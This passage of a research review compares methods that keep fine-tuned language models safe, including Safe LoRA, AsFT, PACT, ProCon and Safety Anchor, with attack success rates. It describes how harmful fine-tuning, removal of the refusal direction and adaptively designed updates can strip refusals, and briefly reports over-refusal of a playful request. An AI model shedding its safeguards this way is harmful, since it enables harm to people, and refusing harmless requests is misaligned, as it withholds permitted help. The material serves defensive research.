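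One remedy is to make the alignment deeper before any customer fine-tunes the model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, half the time with part of a harmful answer already in place, so that the model learned to return to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to maintain its general ability. This training cut ASR from 42.1% to 2.8% when the response started with five harmful tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues found that training of this kind helps less when the harmful passage comes later. ASR was 3.8% with a 25-token passage at the start of the response and 18.4% with one at a random point in a refusal. Training on passages at varied positions lowered the 18.4% to 2.7%.

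Deeper alignment also survives fine-tuning somewhat better. After ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, the model that Qi and colleagues had trained this way had an ASR of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, its ASR was 55.2%, which was still far from safe, compared with 88.9% for the original. Adding the constrained loss with a warm-up reduced its ASR to 5.2%, about the same as the 4.6% that the constraint achieved on the original model.

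## Can a constraint aim at refusal more precisely than by token position?

Constrained fine-tuning protects the first few tokens of every training response, whether or not they relate to refusal. This can limit how well the model learns the customer's task, and it leaves the rest of the response almost unprotected. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead constrain only quantities related to refusal. Some constrain the model's scores for particular words, and others its internal activations.

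### Safety Token Regularization

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, chose their words by reading the standard refusals of aligned models and picking three common ones: "I", "cannot" and "can't". Their method, Safety Token Regularization, penalises changes in the logits, or raw scores, of those words. With ℓ for a logit and L_user for the customer's loss, the full loss is

L = L_user + λ × the average over response positions of Σ (ℓ_aligned − ℓ)²

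where the sum runs over the chosen tokens. The penalty applies throughout the customer's own responses, so the provider needs no safety examples. It does need the aligned model's logits, and computing them made each training step 1.34 times as slow.

After one epoch on Alpaca with a rank-32 adapter, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 31.7% of test requests, according to a safety classifier. With the penalty on "I" alone, it gave none. The same penalty reduced the rate from 14.5% to 1.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For models trained on 100 harmful examples, the penalty reduced the rate from 62.3% to zero in the Llama 2 model, and penalising both "I" and "cannot" reduced it from 47.3% to 4.0% in the Llama 3 model. The penalty had little effect on task performance, with the evaluation loss rising from 0.79 to 0.80 in one comparison.

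Judging by the formula, one would expect worse results than these, because a steady logit does not guarantee a steady probability. Suppose "I" has a logit of 5, "Sure" has a logit of 2, and no other token matters. The model then begins with "I" 95% of the time. If training raises the logit of "Sure" to 8, the probability of "I" falls to 5%, but the penalty is still zero.

The penalty probably works partly by restraining training in general. Bach and Tran found that applying it to randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer, and they are unsure why. One plausible reason is that a logit is the dot product of the last layer's activations with the token's vector, so holding any logit steady limits how those activations can change. The penalty also helped with ordinary learning. With a rank-64 adapter, average accuracy on a set of commonsense questions was 70.8% with the penalty and 54.8%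 with plain LoRA, which had become unstable.

A provider would still have to choose λ. Bach and Tran generally used larger values for high-risk data and smaller ones for harmless data, but a provider often does not know which kind it has.

### PACT

PACT (Preserving Safety Alignment via Constrained Tokens), a method by Wang, Shi and colleagues, chooses which tokens to constrain by comparing the aligned model with its unaligned base version. The aligned model first answers a set of harmful questions. Both models then compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position in those answers. PACT averages the difference for each token and keeps the 50 tokens whose probability alignment raised most. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also a comma, "or" and "but". The list differs between models, so the provider has to repeat the measurement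 for each one.

To check whether these tokens matter, Wang, Shi and colleagues added 5 to the tokens' logits in Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost to random tokens gave an ASR of 35.0%. But when they blocked the 50 tokens entirely, ASR rose only to 41.5%, so the model could usually avoid a harmful answer without them.

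During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL divergence, weighted by three, to the ordinary loss. The divergence covers only the 50 tokens. To set its target, PACT multiplies each token's probability in the aligned model by that token's measured difference. Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.6 and a difference of 0.2, and "can" has a probability of 0.3 and a difference of 0.1. The products are 0.12 and 0.03, so the target gives "I" 80% of their combined probability, compared with 67% in the aligned model. The loss therefore pulls the model somewhat beyond its original behaviour, towards the tokens whose probability alignment raised most.

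On a harmful training example, the aligned model computes its target probabilities with the start of the harmful answer already in context, so the target favours refusal less. To compensate, PACT runs the aligned model a second time without the customer's prompt and blends the two sets of logits. At the early positions, the second run gets a weight between about 0.27 and 0.73, depending on how widely the models spread their probability over the 50 tokens. The weight fades later in the response.

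The next table extends the comparison with constrained fine-tuning on data that are 10% harmful. The ASR column lists the aligned model's figure on HarmBench, then the results for position-based constraints and PACT.

| Model and task | Accuracy: ordinary / PACT | ASR: aligned / by position / PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.7% / 80.9% | 7.0% / 80.0% / 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 95.9% / 92.8% | 7.0% / 45.5% / 20.5% |
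| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 89.9% / 89.1% | 7.0% / 45.5% / 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% / 75.8% | 9.5% / 78.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 46.4% / 44.2% | 16.0% / 34.5% / 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 75.7% / 79.8% | 0.0% / 42.5% / 14.5% |

PACT was safer in every row, but the choice of tokens explains little of the gain. On AG News, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave an ASR of 73.0%. Limiting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the ASR to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the run without the prompt lowered it to 10.5%. Nobody has reported results for that second run with the whole vocabulary, which would show whether the tokens need to be chosen.

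PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory. When every harmful training answer began with a fixed refusal, which might fool a defence based on refusal words, ASR was 5.5% with PACT and 95.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is a concern when a Llama model refuses more than it did before.

### The refusal direction

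Each layer of a language model computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for each token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that one direction in these vectors largely controls refusal. Removing this direction from the hidden states at every layer and position made chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests begin to comply. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

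The calculation is simple. Someone runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, records a layer's hidden state at the end of each prompt, and averages each set. The refusal direction r is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

r = (mean_harmful − mean_harmless) / ‖mean_harmful − mean_harmless‖

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a typical version with 450 prompts of each kind. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) collects candidate directions from every layer at template tokens, such as the marker that ends the user's turn in Llama 2.

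If hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (2, −1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a hidden state h onto r is the dot product r · h, which is 5.4 for the harmful average and 0.4 for the harmless one.

### ProCon

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recalculated this direction during fine-tuning and found that it turned away from its original position in all three models they tested. It turned fastest in the first epoch. Their method, ProCon, keeps the original direction for each layer and penalises any change in the projection onto it:

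L = L_user + α × the sum over layers and response tokens of |r · h − r · h_aligned|

In the two-number example, suppose training moves a hidden state from (5, 3) to (1, 6). The state has moved five units, but its projection onto r is still 5.4, so the penalty is zero. Training on the customer's task can therefore move the state in any direction at right angles to r without penalty.

A light penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) preserved task accuracy but gave limited protection, while a strong one (α of 1 or 2) was safer but reduced the gain on the task. Du and colleagues therefore start with extra epochs under the strong penalty, then run the usual ten without any penalty. Llama models needed about four extra epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding 1,000 safety examples typically halved the number of extra epochs.

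They fine-tuned on reasoning problems and Alpaca conversations. The table gives the average ASR on six sets of harmful requests, four of which use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). They judged whether each attack had succeeded by searching for set phrases.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
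| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty early, with safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

In the last row, accuracy on the reasoning problems stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit of acting early fits the earlier result that a learning-rate warm-up can prevent much of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data.

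On Llama 2, safety examples without any penalty lowered ASR to 35.3%, so both the examples and the penalty contributed to the reduction. The comparison includes no such run for the other two models, and the fall from 37.9% to 9.2% on Llama 3 may be due more to the examples than to the penalty. When the training data also contained 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's ASR was 39.8% with the early penalty, 46.4% with safety examples and 15.2% with both.

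### RefusalGuard

Refusals may depend on more than one direction. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri protect a refusal cone, which contains every combination, in non-negative amounts, of a few directions that promote refusal. They also replace the LoRA adapter with representation fine-tuning, which freezes all the model's weights and learns small edits to its hidden states. If an edit changes h to h̃, and P projects onto the subspace that the cone's directions span, the loss is

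L = L_user + λ × the average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖², summed over the edited layers

The provider needs prompts for estimating the cone, but no safety examples during training.

The clearest evidence comes from varying λ on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the kind of edit stays the same and only the penalty changes. The aligned model started with an ASR of 7%. Without the penalty, ASR rose to 41%, with a task score of 0.781. With λ = 0.1, ASR was 12% and the task score was 0.772. With λ = 0.5, they were 7% and 0.749.

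Asif and Amiri also compared RefusalGuard with LoRA by fine-tuning the same Llama model on harmless data: mathematics, medical questions or general instructions. ASR on DirectHarm4 was 33% to 34.5% with LoRA and 5% to 5.5% with RefusalGuard, but accuracy was about two points lower with RefusalGuard. They then trained five models, from 2 to 14 billion parameters, on ten harmful examples. ASR was 67.5% to 72% with LoRA and 1.8% to 6.7% with RefusalGuard, but accuracy on GSM8K was 9 to 10 points lower with RefusalGuard.

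Asif and Amiri's ASR figures probably overstate how much protection RefusalGuard gives. In the harmful test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RefusalGuard had an ASR of only 2.0% on DirectHarm4, but 33.0% of the responses received a maximum or near-maximum rating for harm, compared with 65.5% for LoRA. Some responses may open with a refusal and then comply, but Asif and Amiri do not explain the gap between the ASR and the harm ratings.

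### Safety Anchor

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, argue that constraints inside the network are in the wrong place. A model computes each token's logit from its final hidden state, so a harmful token can win only if that state changes to favour it, whatever happens in earlier layers. They call this state a bottleneck and hold it steady on a few harmful prompts, the anchors:

L = L_user + λ × the average over anchors x′ of ‖h(x′) − h_aligned(x′)‖²

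Here h is the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the prompt. The main experiments used eight anchors, such as "How to launder money successfully?", and λ = 50. The provider computes the aligned model's states once and stores them, so training took only 1.07 times as long.

The state at the end of the prompt determines the first token of the response. Safety Anchor therefore preserves the first token's probabilities, as constrained fine-tuning does, but on harmful prompts instead of the customer's examples. The openings of ordinary answers can still change, which matters most when the whole answer is a single label. The method relies on the rest of the refusal following from its opening.

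The table compares the two on Llama-3.1-8B, after 20 epochs on data that are 10% harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score, then task accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary | Constrained by position | Safety Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67.8 / 94.6% | 25.9 / 93.1% | 5.8 / 94.2% |
| AG News | 69.7 / 91.0% | 30.1 / 89.4% | 5.1 / 90.1% |
| GSM8K | 71.1 / 82.8% | 20.7 / 88.0% | 5.6 / 82.6% |

On film reviews, the harmful score was 6.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.8 for Gemma-1.1-7B. Even a single anchor lowered the Llama model's score from 67.8 to about 6.

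One anchor can protect against many harmful requests because the aligned model gives them similar final states. The squared distance from an anchor about bomb-making averaged about 2.5 for unseen harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless prompts. However, the harmless prompts were film reviews, which look nothing like harmful requests. A harmless question about killing weeds might lie much closer to the anchor, and Lu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

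### Can training go around the constraint?

Each method leaves different parts of the model's behaviour free.

| Method | What it constrains | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Token Regularization | Logits of a few refusal words in the customer's responses | All other logits |
| PACT | Probabilities of 50 tokens in the customer's responses | Preferences among all other tokens |
| ProCon | Each layer's projection onto one direction | Everything at right angles to it |
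| RefusalGuard | The part of each edit inside a refusal subspace | The rest of the edit |
| Safety Anchor | The final hidden state on a few harmful prompts | Inner layers, and behaviour on other prompts |

A large network may be able to learn harmful behaviour through whatever stays free. Lu and colleagues give four pieces of evidence for this:

- They trained on harmful data while penalising the distance of the weights from those of the aligned model. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance stayed near 0.9 but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Harmless film reviews had moved the weights by more than 2.
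- They penalised changes in the hidden states at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the average change stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.
- They trained rank-1 adapters with the matrix A frozen at random values, which confines the update to a tiny random part of the weight space. All eight attempts produced harmful scores above 65.
- They moved the Safety Anchor penalty to earlier layers. The harmful score was 76.8 at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 and 5.8 at layer 32, the last one.

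The last result happens because a constraint on an inner state doesn't restrict the layers after it. Suppose the state is 2 and the next layer multiplies it by 3, giving 6. Training can leave the state at 2, which satisfies the constraint, and change the multiplier to −3, giving −6.

This is strong evidence against relying on the total amount of change, or on one inner layer while later layers remain trainable. It is weaker evidence against ProCon and RefusalGuard, which Lu and colleagues did not test. ProCon constrains every layer, including the last. RefusalGuard freezes the weights, so training cannot change later layers to reverse a signal. But its penalty compares the hidden state only immediately before and after each edit. An early edit can therefore avoid the refusal subspace at its own layer and still alter the refusal signal in later layers, once the frozen layers have transformed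 the edited state.

Constraining the last layer is evidently not enough if most of its state can still move. When Du and colleagues applied ProCon's light penalty only at the last layer, Llama 2's ASR was 48.3%, compared with 28.8% when they applied it at all layers. This need not contradict the bottleneck argument, because ProCon holds only one direction steady on the customer's examples, while Safety Anchor holds the entire final state steady on harmful prompts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) constrains weights and activations together, on the grounds that either can drift and cause harm when a method protects only the other.

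Safety Anchor might also be bypassed, since a model could keep refusing prompts like the anchors while complying with others. Lu and colleagues tested a simple case by pairing harmful requests with compliance only when the requests ended in a trigger word. With the trigger, the harmful score was 65.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 with Safety Anchor, so the protection extended to slightly altered prompts. A harder test would keep the anchors as plain questions but put the harmful requests in the customer's own unusual format, as in the "obedient agent" data that ordinary safety examples failed to protect against.

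## Can the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model show which adapter updates are safe?

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, limiting how far the weights moved did not stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. A defence that acts on the weights therefore has to identify which directions of movement are harmful. An obvious place to look for them is the weight difference V, the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base version, which contains everything that alignment changed. Developers such as Meta and Google publish both versions of many open models, so computing V takes only a subtraction and no safety examples.

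### How Safe LoRA corrects an adapter

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use V to correct an adapter after ordinary LoRA training. They treat each weight matrix that has an adapter as a separate layer and take four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get V for that layer.
2. Build a matrix C from V and multiply the adapter's update, ΔW = BA, by it. The product CΔW should be the part of the update that lies in the directions alignment used.
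3. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

The threshold limits how many layers are replaced, because replacing more tends to reduce performance on the customer's task. A provider can instead fix the number of layers and replace those with the lowest similarity.

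Some papers, including *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), class Safe LoRA as a repair rather than a defence during fine-tuning, because it is applied entirely after training. Later work turned the same idea into a training loss.

### What the projection does

The standard formula for projecting onto the directions in V is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Computing it took 2.17 seconds on a modern GPU, so Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version that took 0.0086 seconds:

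C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They describe C as an approximation of Ĉ, but it behaves quite differently.

Suppose V = diag(2, 0.1), a matrix with 2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so alignment changed the first direction 20 times as much as the second. Then VVᵀ = diag(4, 0.01) and ‖V‖ is about 2.0025, so C is about diag(2, 0.005). C reweights the directions according to how strongly alignment changed them, doubling the first and nearly erasing the second. It is therefore not a true projection, which either keeps a direction or removes it, and has the same effect whether applied once or twice.

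For example, an adapter update of diag(0.2, 1) lies mostly in the second direction. Multiplying it by C gives about diag(0.4, 0.005), which has a cosine similarity of 0.21 with the original update. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA therefore replaces the update with this result. An update of diag(1, 1) has a similarity of 0.71, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged, including the half in the second direction, where alignment hardly changed the weights.

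The exact formula has a different problem because it ignores how large alignment's changes were. For the same V, Ĉ = diag(1, 1), the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. This happens whenever V is invertible, meaning that V is square and alignment changed every direction at least slightly. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, and training that updates every weight would normally change every direction. Every layer should then have a similarity of 1, and the exact version of Safe LoRA should do nothing.

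Hsu and colleagues do not discuss this case, and their results are inconsistent with it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the average harm score, on GPT-4's scale from 1 to 5, was 4.66 without a defence, 1.18 with the exact version and 1.06 with the fast one. An identity matrix would have left the score at 4.66. Rounding errors may explain the discrepancy, since inverting VᵀV is numerically unstable when some directions barely changed.

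The fast version also depends on the size of V. If every entry of V were 100 times smaller, C would be about diag(0.02, 0.00005). The similarity scores would stay the same, but Safe LoRA would shrink any update it replaced almost to zero.

Real models are probably in this position. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ratio of the sum of V's singular values to the largest, σ₁, averages about 700 across the matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix with that ratio, ‖V‖ is at least 11 times σ₁, so the largest factor in C, σ₁²/‖V‖, is at most ‖V‖/120. For C to keep even the strongest direction at full length, ‖V‖ would have to reach 120, and a typical weight would have to change by 0.03. That is roughly as large as the weights themselves, and alignment almost certainly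 changes them far less. Replacing a layer's update with CΔW is therefore probably close to deleting it.

### Results for Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each layer, or 64 matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The dialogue data contain 1,000 conversations to summarise plus 100 harmful examples. Any response without a refusal phrase counted towards the attack success rate (ASR). For the dialogue data, the task score is the overlap with reference summaries. For the other datasets, it is the score from 1 to 10 on a conversation test. Each cell gives the figures before fine-tuning, after ordinary LoRA and after Safe LoRA.

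| Model and data | Layers replaced | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | All | 3.0% / 95.8% / 3.0% | 6.31 / 4.54 / 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 harmful examples | All | 7.3% / 94.9% / 6.4% | 5.18 / 5.85 / 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, dialogue data | About 11% | 3.0% / 45.5% / 8.8% | 34.0 / 50.7 / 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dialogue data | About 35% | 6.4% / 20.6% / 10.3% | 28.7 / 49.4 / 49.0 |
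| Gemma, dialogue data | Not stated | 2.1% / 93.3% / 32.4% | 32.4 / 50.0 / 46.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | Not stated | 3.0% / 86.7% / 6.7% | 6.31 / 5.06 / 5.62 |

In the first two rows, the corrected models have nearly the same safety and helpfulness as the aligned models had before fine-tuning. Deleting the adapter would have the same result. This is a good outcome when the data contain only harmful examples, but it is weak evidence that V can separate safe updates from harmful ones.

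The dialogue data are a better test. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, replacing only 7 of the 64 updates removed most of the harm and kept nearly all the gain on the task. With clean dialogues, the same correction lowered ASR from 9.7% to 3.9% without reducing overlap. The similarity test may therefore be good at finding the layers that matter for safety. Hsu and colleagues did not report the effect of simply deleting the same seven updates, or seven chosen at random, so it is unclear how much V contributes.

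The Alpaca figure of 86.7% overstates the damage. The average harm score was only 2.25 out of 5, so many responses evidently lacked a refusal phrase without being very harmful.

Choosing how many layers to replace is difficult in practice because a provider would not know what share of the data is harmful. Hsu and colleagues kept ASR at about 9% to 12% by replacing 7 layers when harmful examples were about 10% of the dialogue data, 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. They needed to replace a larger share of layers in Llama 3 than in Llama 2, and suggest that Llama 3's weaker alignment makes V less effective. Thresholds do not carry over between models either. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for Llama 2, while *SafeMERGE* (2025) searched between 0.1 and 1.0 and *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used 0.85 and 0.95.

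### AsFT: restraining the adapter during training

Yang and colleagues argue that replacing some layers after training breaks up features that the layers learned together. Their method, Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning (AsFT), applies the restraint throughout training by penalising the part of each update that C would remove:

L = L_user + λ‖ΔW − CΔW‖²

With a true projection onto the first direction, diag(1, 0), the penalty on an update of diag(0.2, 1) would be λ × 1², because movement along the first direction would not be penalized.

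In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, with λ = 1. Each table cell gives the harmful score for Llama-2-7B-Chat, as measured by the BeaverTails moderation model, followed by the task score.

| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| AG News | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
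| GSM8K | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| General instructions | 20.4 / 49.8 | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 |

AsFT was safer than Safe LoRA on every task and performed the task better. On AG News, it lowered the harmful score from 73.6 to 15.2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 49.2 to 5.2 for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and from 32.0 to 6.0 for Gemma-2-9B-It. In full fine-tuning, it took 7.5% more time and used 8.3% more memory than ordinary training.

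AsFT's protection weakened as the share of harmful data rose. When 30% of the AG News examples were harmful, Llama 2's harmful score was 21.6 with AsFT and 65.2 with ordinary LoRA. The results are also not entirely consistent, since the harmful score on GSM8K with λ = 1 is 14.4 in the main comparison but 3.2 in the experiment that varied λ.

Yang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, although one of their examples suggests that they should have. When asked how to be a grinch at Christmas, the AsFT model responded that it could not encourage harmful or unethical activities. The ordinarily fine-tuned model recommended being mean and wearing a green costume. The judge labelled that answer unethical, so refusing a playful question like this one lowers the harmful score.

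### The narrow safety basin

The case for AsFT is based on how far the weights can move before a model becomes unsafe. Earlier research had found a "safety basin", a region around the aligned weights where random changes do little harm and outside which safety drops sharply. Yang and colleagues instead moved the weights along two chosen directions, V and a harmful direction, which is the change in the weights produced by fine-tuning on harmful data. They tested each altered model on 80 AdvBench requests to find how far the weights could move, relative to the size of each layer's weights, while the model stayed safe.

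| Model | Longest safe move along V | Longest safe move along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.659 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.307 | 0.005 |

The safe region is 13 to 67 times as long in one direction as in the other, so AsFT calls it a narrow safety basin. AsFT also reports that harmful directions are almost at right angles to V, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 across four harmful datasets and training sets of 10 to 500 examples. The method therefore treats everything at right angles to V as potentially harmful.

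That last step does not follow, because in a space with millions of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, including V and whatever direction the customer's task requires. The random directions that Yang and colleagues tried had a cosine similarity with V of only 0.0085. The original safety basin shows that models stay safe after moderate movement in random directions, so most directions at right angles to V are probably harmless. AsFT's penalty covers the harmful ones because it applies to nearly every direction.

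The formula for C makes this more likely. Yang and colleagues start from the exact projection and then switch to the fast version to save time. With the exact projection, the penalty would always be zero if V is invertible. If the fast version of C shrinks every update to almost nothing, ΔW − CΔW is almost the same as ΔW. The penalty is then close to λ‖ΔW‖², which is an ordinary penalty on the size of the adapter's update, and V hardly affects it.

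One of their experiments seems to be evidence against this. When they penalised the part of the update along V instead, harmful scores stayed high at every value of λ, and they conclude that the restraint's effect depends on its direction. But if CΔW is tiny, a penalty on it is tiny too, so the experiment may have compared a strong penalty with almost none. They did not report a run with a plain penalty on the size of the update, which would settle the question.

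Another result also suggests that AsFT works mainly by limiting the size of updates. For models whose base version is not public, Yang and colleagues propose estimating a harmful direction from harmful data and restraining movement along it. Averaged over five dataset sizes on AG News, the harmful score was 14.8 with ordinary LoRA, 9.0 with this variant and 3.2 with standard AsFT. The variant therefore protected the model less than standard AsFT, which restrains nearly all movement. If AsFT does work mainly by limiting size, it may share the weakness that Lu and colleagues found in penalties on distance.

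### CSULoRA: shrinking doubtful parts gradually

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) returns to correcting a finished adapter, but with a true projection. It keeps only the strongest directions in V, enough to account for 95% of the sum of its squared singular values. For V = diag(2, 0.1), the first direction accounts for 4/4.01, or 99.8%, so the method keeps only that direction and the projection is diag(1, 0). Because the method discards directions that alignment barely changed, the projection can differ from the identity even when V is invertible. The projection also does not depend on the overall size of V.

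They also apply the projection on both sides of the update. A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and V has strong directions for each. This splits ΔW into four parts, depending on whether the input side, the output side, both or neither lie in V's strong directions. CSULoRA leaves the part inside both unchanged and multiplies each other part b by

γ_b = 1/(1 + λ_b), where λ_b = E_b / (E_inside + 0.05 × E_total)

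E is the sum of the squared entries in a part. The factor comes from a compromise between staying close to the original update and shrinking the part. It has the same form as the factor in the single-weight example for Lisa.

Suppose the rows of ΔW are (1, 1) and (1, 3). With the projection diag(1, 0) on both sides, each entry is one of the four parts. The top-left entry lies inside both sets of strong directions, and the 3 lies inside neither. The squared entries, 1, 1, 1 and 9, sum to 12, so the denominator is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The two mixed entries have λ = 0.63 and shrink to 0.62, while the 3 has λ = 5.6 and shrinks to 0.45. A part that dominates the update shrinks most but never disappears. Even if the whole update lay in one doubtful part, λ would be 20 and about 5% of the update would remain.

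The provider doesn't have to choose a threshold. A final step compresses the corrected adapter back to its original rank, so it is no larger than before.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models on 19,000 examples of instructions with precise constraints, plus 1,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails. They used IFEval to measure the share of constraints and prompts that the models satisfied, and AdvBench to measure ASR. Each cell gives the IFEval score, then ASR.

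| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.6% / 2.7% | 76.5% / 2.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.0% / 60.6% | 84.4% / 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% / 62.1% | 85.1% / 4.0% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% / 1.7% | 85.8% / 1.4% |

CSULoRA brought the attack success rate below its original level on both models. It kept all of the task gain on Gemma but only about 60% of it on Llama. Safe LoRA worked almost as well on Gemma but did not work on Llama, where its default threshold of 0.5 may have been wrong.

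Deleting a few layers did not have the same effect. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) describes a method that removes the layers whose updates differ most from their projections. With its default setting of ten layers, ASR was still 52.3% on Llama and 50.2% on Gemma.

But the safety evidence for CSULoRA is limited. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues judged responses by searching for refusal phrases, and each result comes from one training run. AdvBench also missed much of the damage in Lyu and colleagues' template experiments. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not compare CSULoRA with shrinking the entire adapter by a constant factor, so it is unclear whether the split into four parts is necessary.

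### Does the weight difference capture safety?

Alignment teaches a model to hold a conversation and follow instructions as well as to be safe, so V contains all of these changes. In *Chat Vector* (2023), adding the difference between Llama 2's chat and base weights to a model further pretrained in Chinese made it follow instructions about as well as fine-tuning did. Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA nevertheless all assume that V's directions are the safe ones.

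V also lacks part of what a model needs for refusal, because that part existed before alignment. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions and found that the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts similarly in both. Alignment seems to connect this existing signal to refusal. V should contain that connection, mixed in with everything else that alignment changed.

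Hsu and colleagues tried to check the assumption by recomputing V, replacing the base model with a copy of the aligned model that they had fine-tuned on harmful data until it lost its refusals. The new V should contain much less about following instructions, yet Safe LoRA worked almost equally well with it. This could mean that both versions of V capture safety, but it could equally mean that the content of V matters little, which would be expected if the correction mostly deletes updates.

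*SafeMERGE* reports a similar check using Qwen-2 and a version of it trained on 500 extra safety examples. Most of the projections were the same whether or not V included the extra safety training, which is hard to explain if safety dominates V.

The methods also ignore the sign of an update. An update of −V would turn the aligned model back into the base model, which does not refuse, yet it lies entirely in the directions that these methods treat as safe. In the example with V = diag(2, 0.1), its similarity score under Safe LoRA is above 0.99, so it would pass the test. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning does not seem to produce such an update, since the harmful directions that Yang and colleagues measured were almost at right angles to V. An attacker who knew the method might try to design data that produces one, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks could get around Safe LoRA.

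V's usefulness also depends on the alignment that produced it. *Dialectics of Alignment* reports that Safe LoRA performed poorly with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model, and uses Zephyr-7B, also built on Mistral-7B, instead. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe the directions they take from V as a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or entangled with things other than safety. A provider could avoid some of these problems by using the model's activations on harmful requests to find the directions to protect, as SaLoRA does.

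## Can an adapter be kept away from the features a model uses to refuse?

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) define safety features as a layer's activations on harmful requests and their safe responses. Their method finds the strongest directions in these activations and stops a LoRA adapter from adding anything along them. Unlike Safe LoRA, it doesn't need the unaligned base version of the model. Two later methods, GuardSpace and CWAC, also start from activations on harmful prompts but restrict which inputs an update can respond to.

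### How fine-tuning moves the safety features

Li and colleagues measured the change with linear probes, which are classifiers that convert a weighted sum of a layer's activations into a probability. They trained one for each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell harmful prompts with safe responses from harmless prompts. When they applied the same probes to copies of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, accuracy fell by more than 10 points at every layer. After fine-tuning with SaLoRA, accuracy stayed close to its original level.

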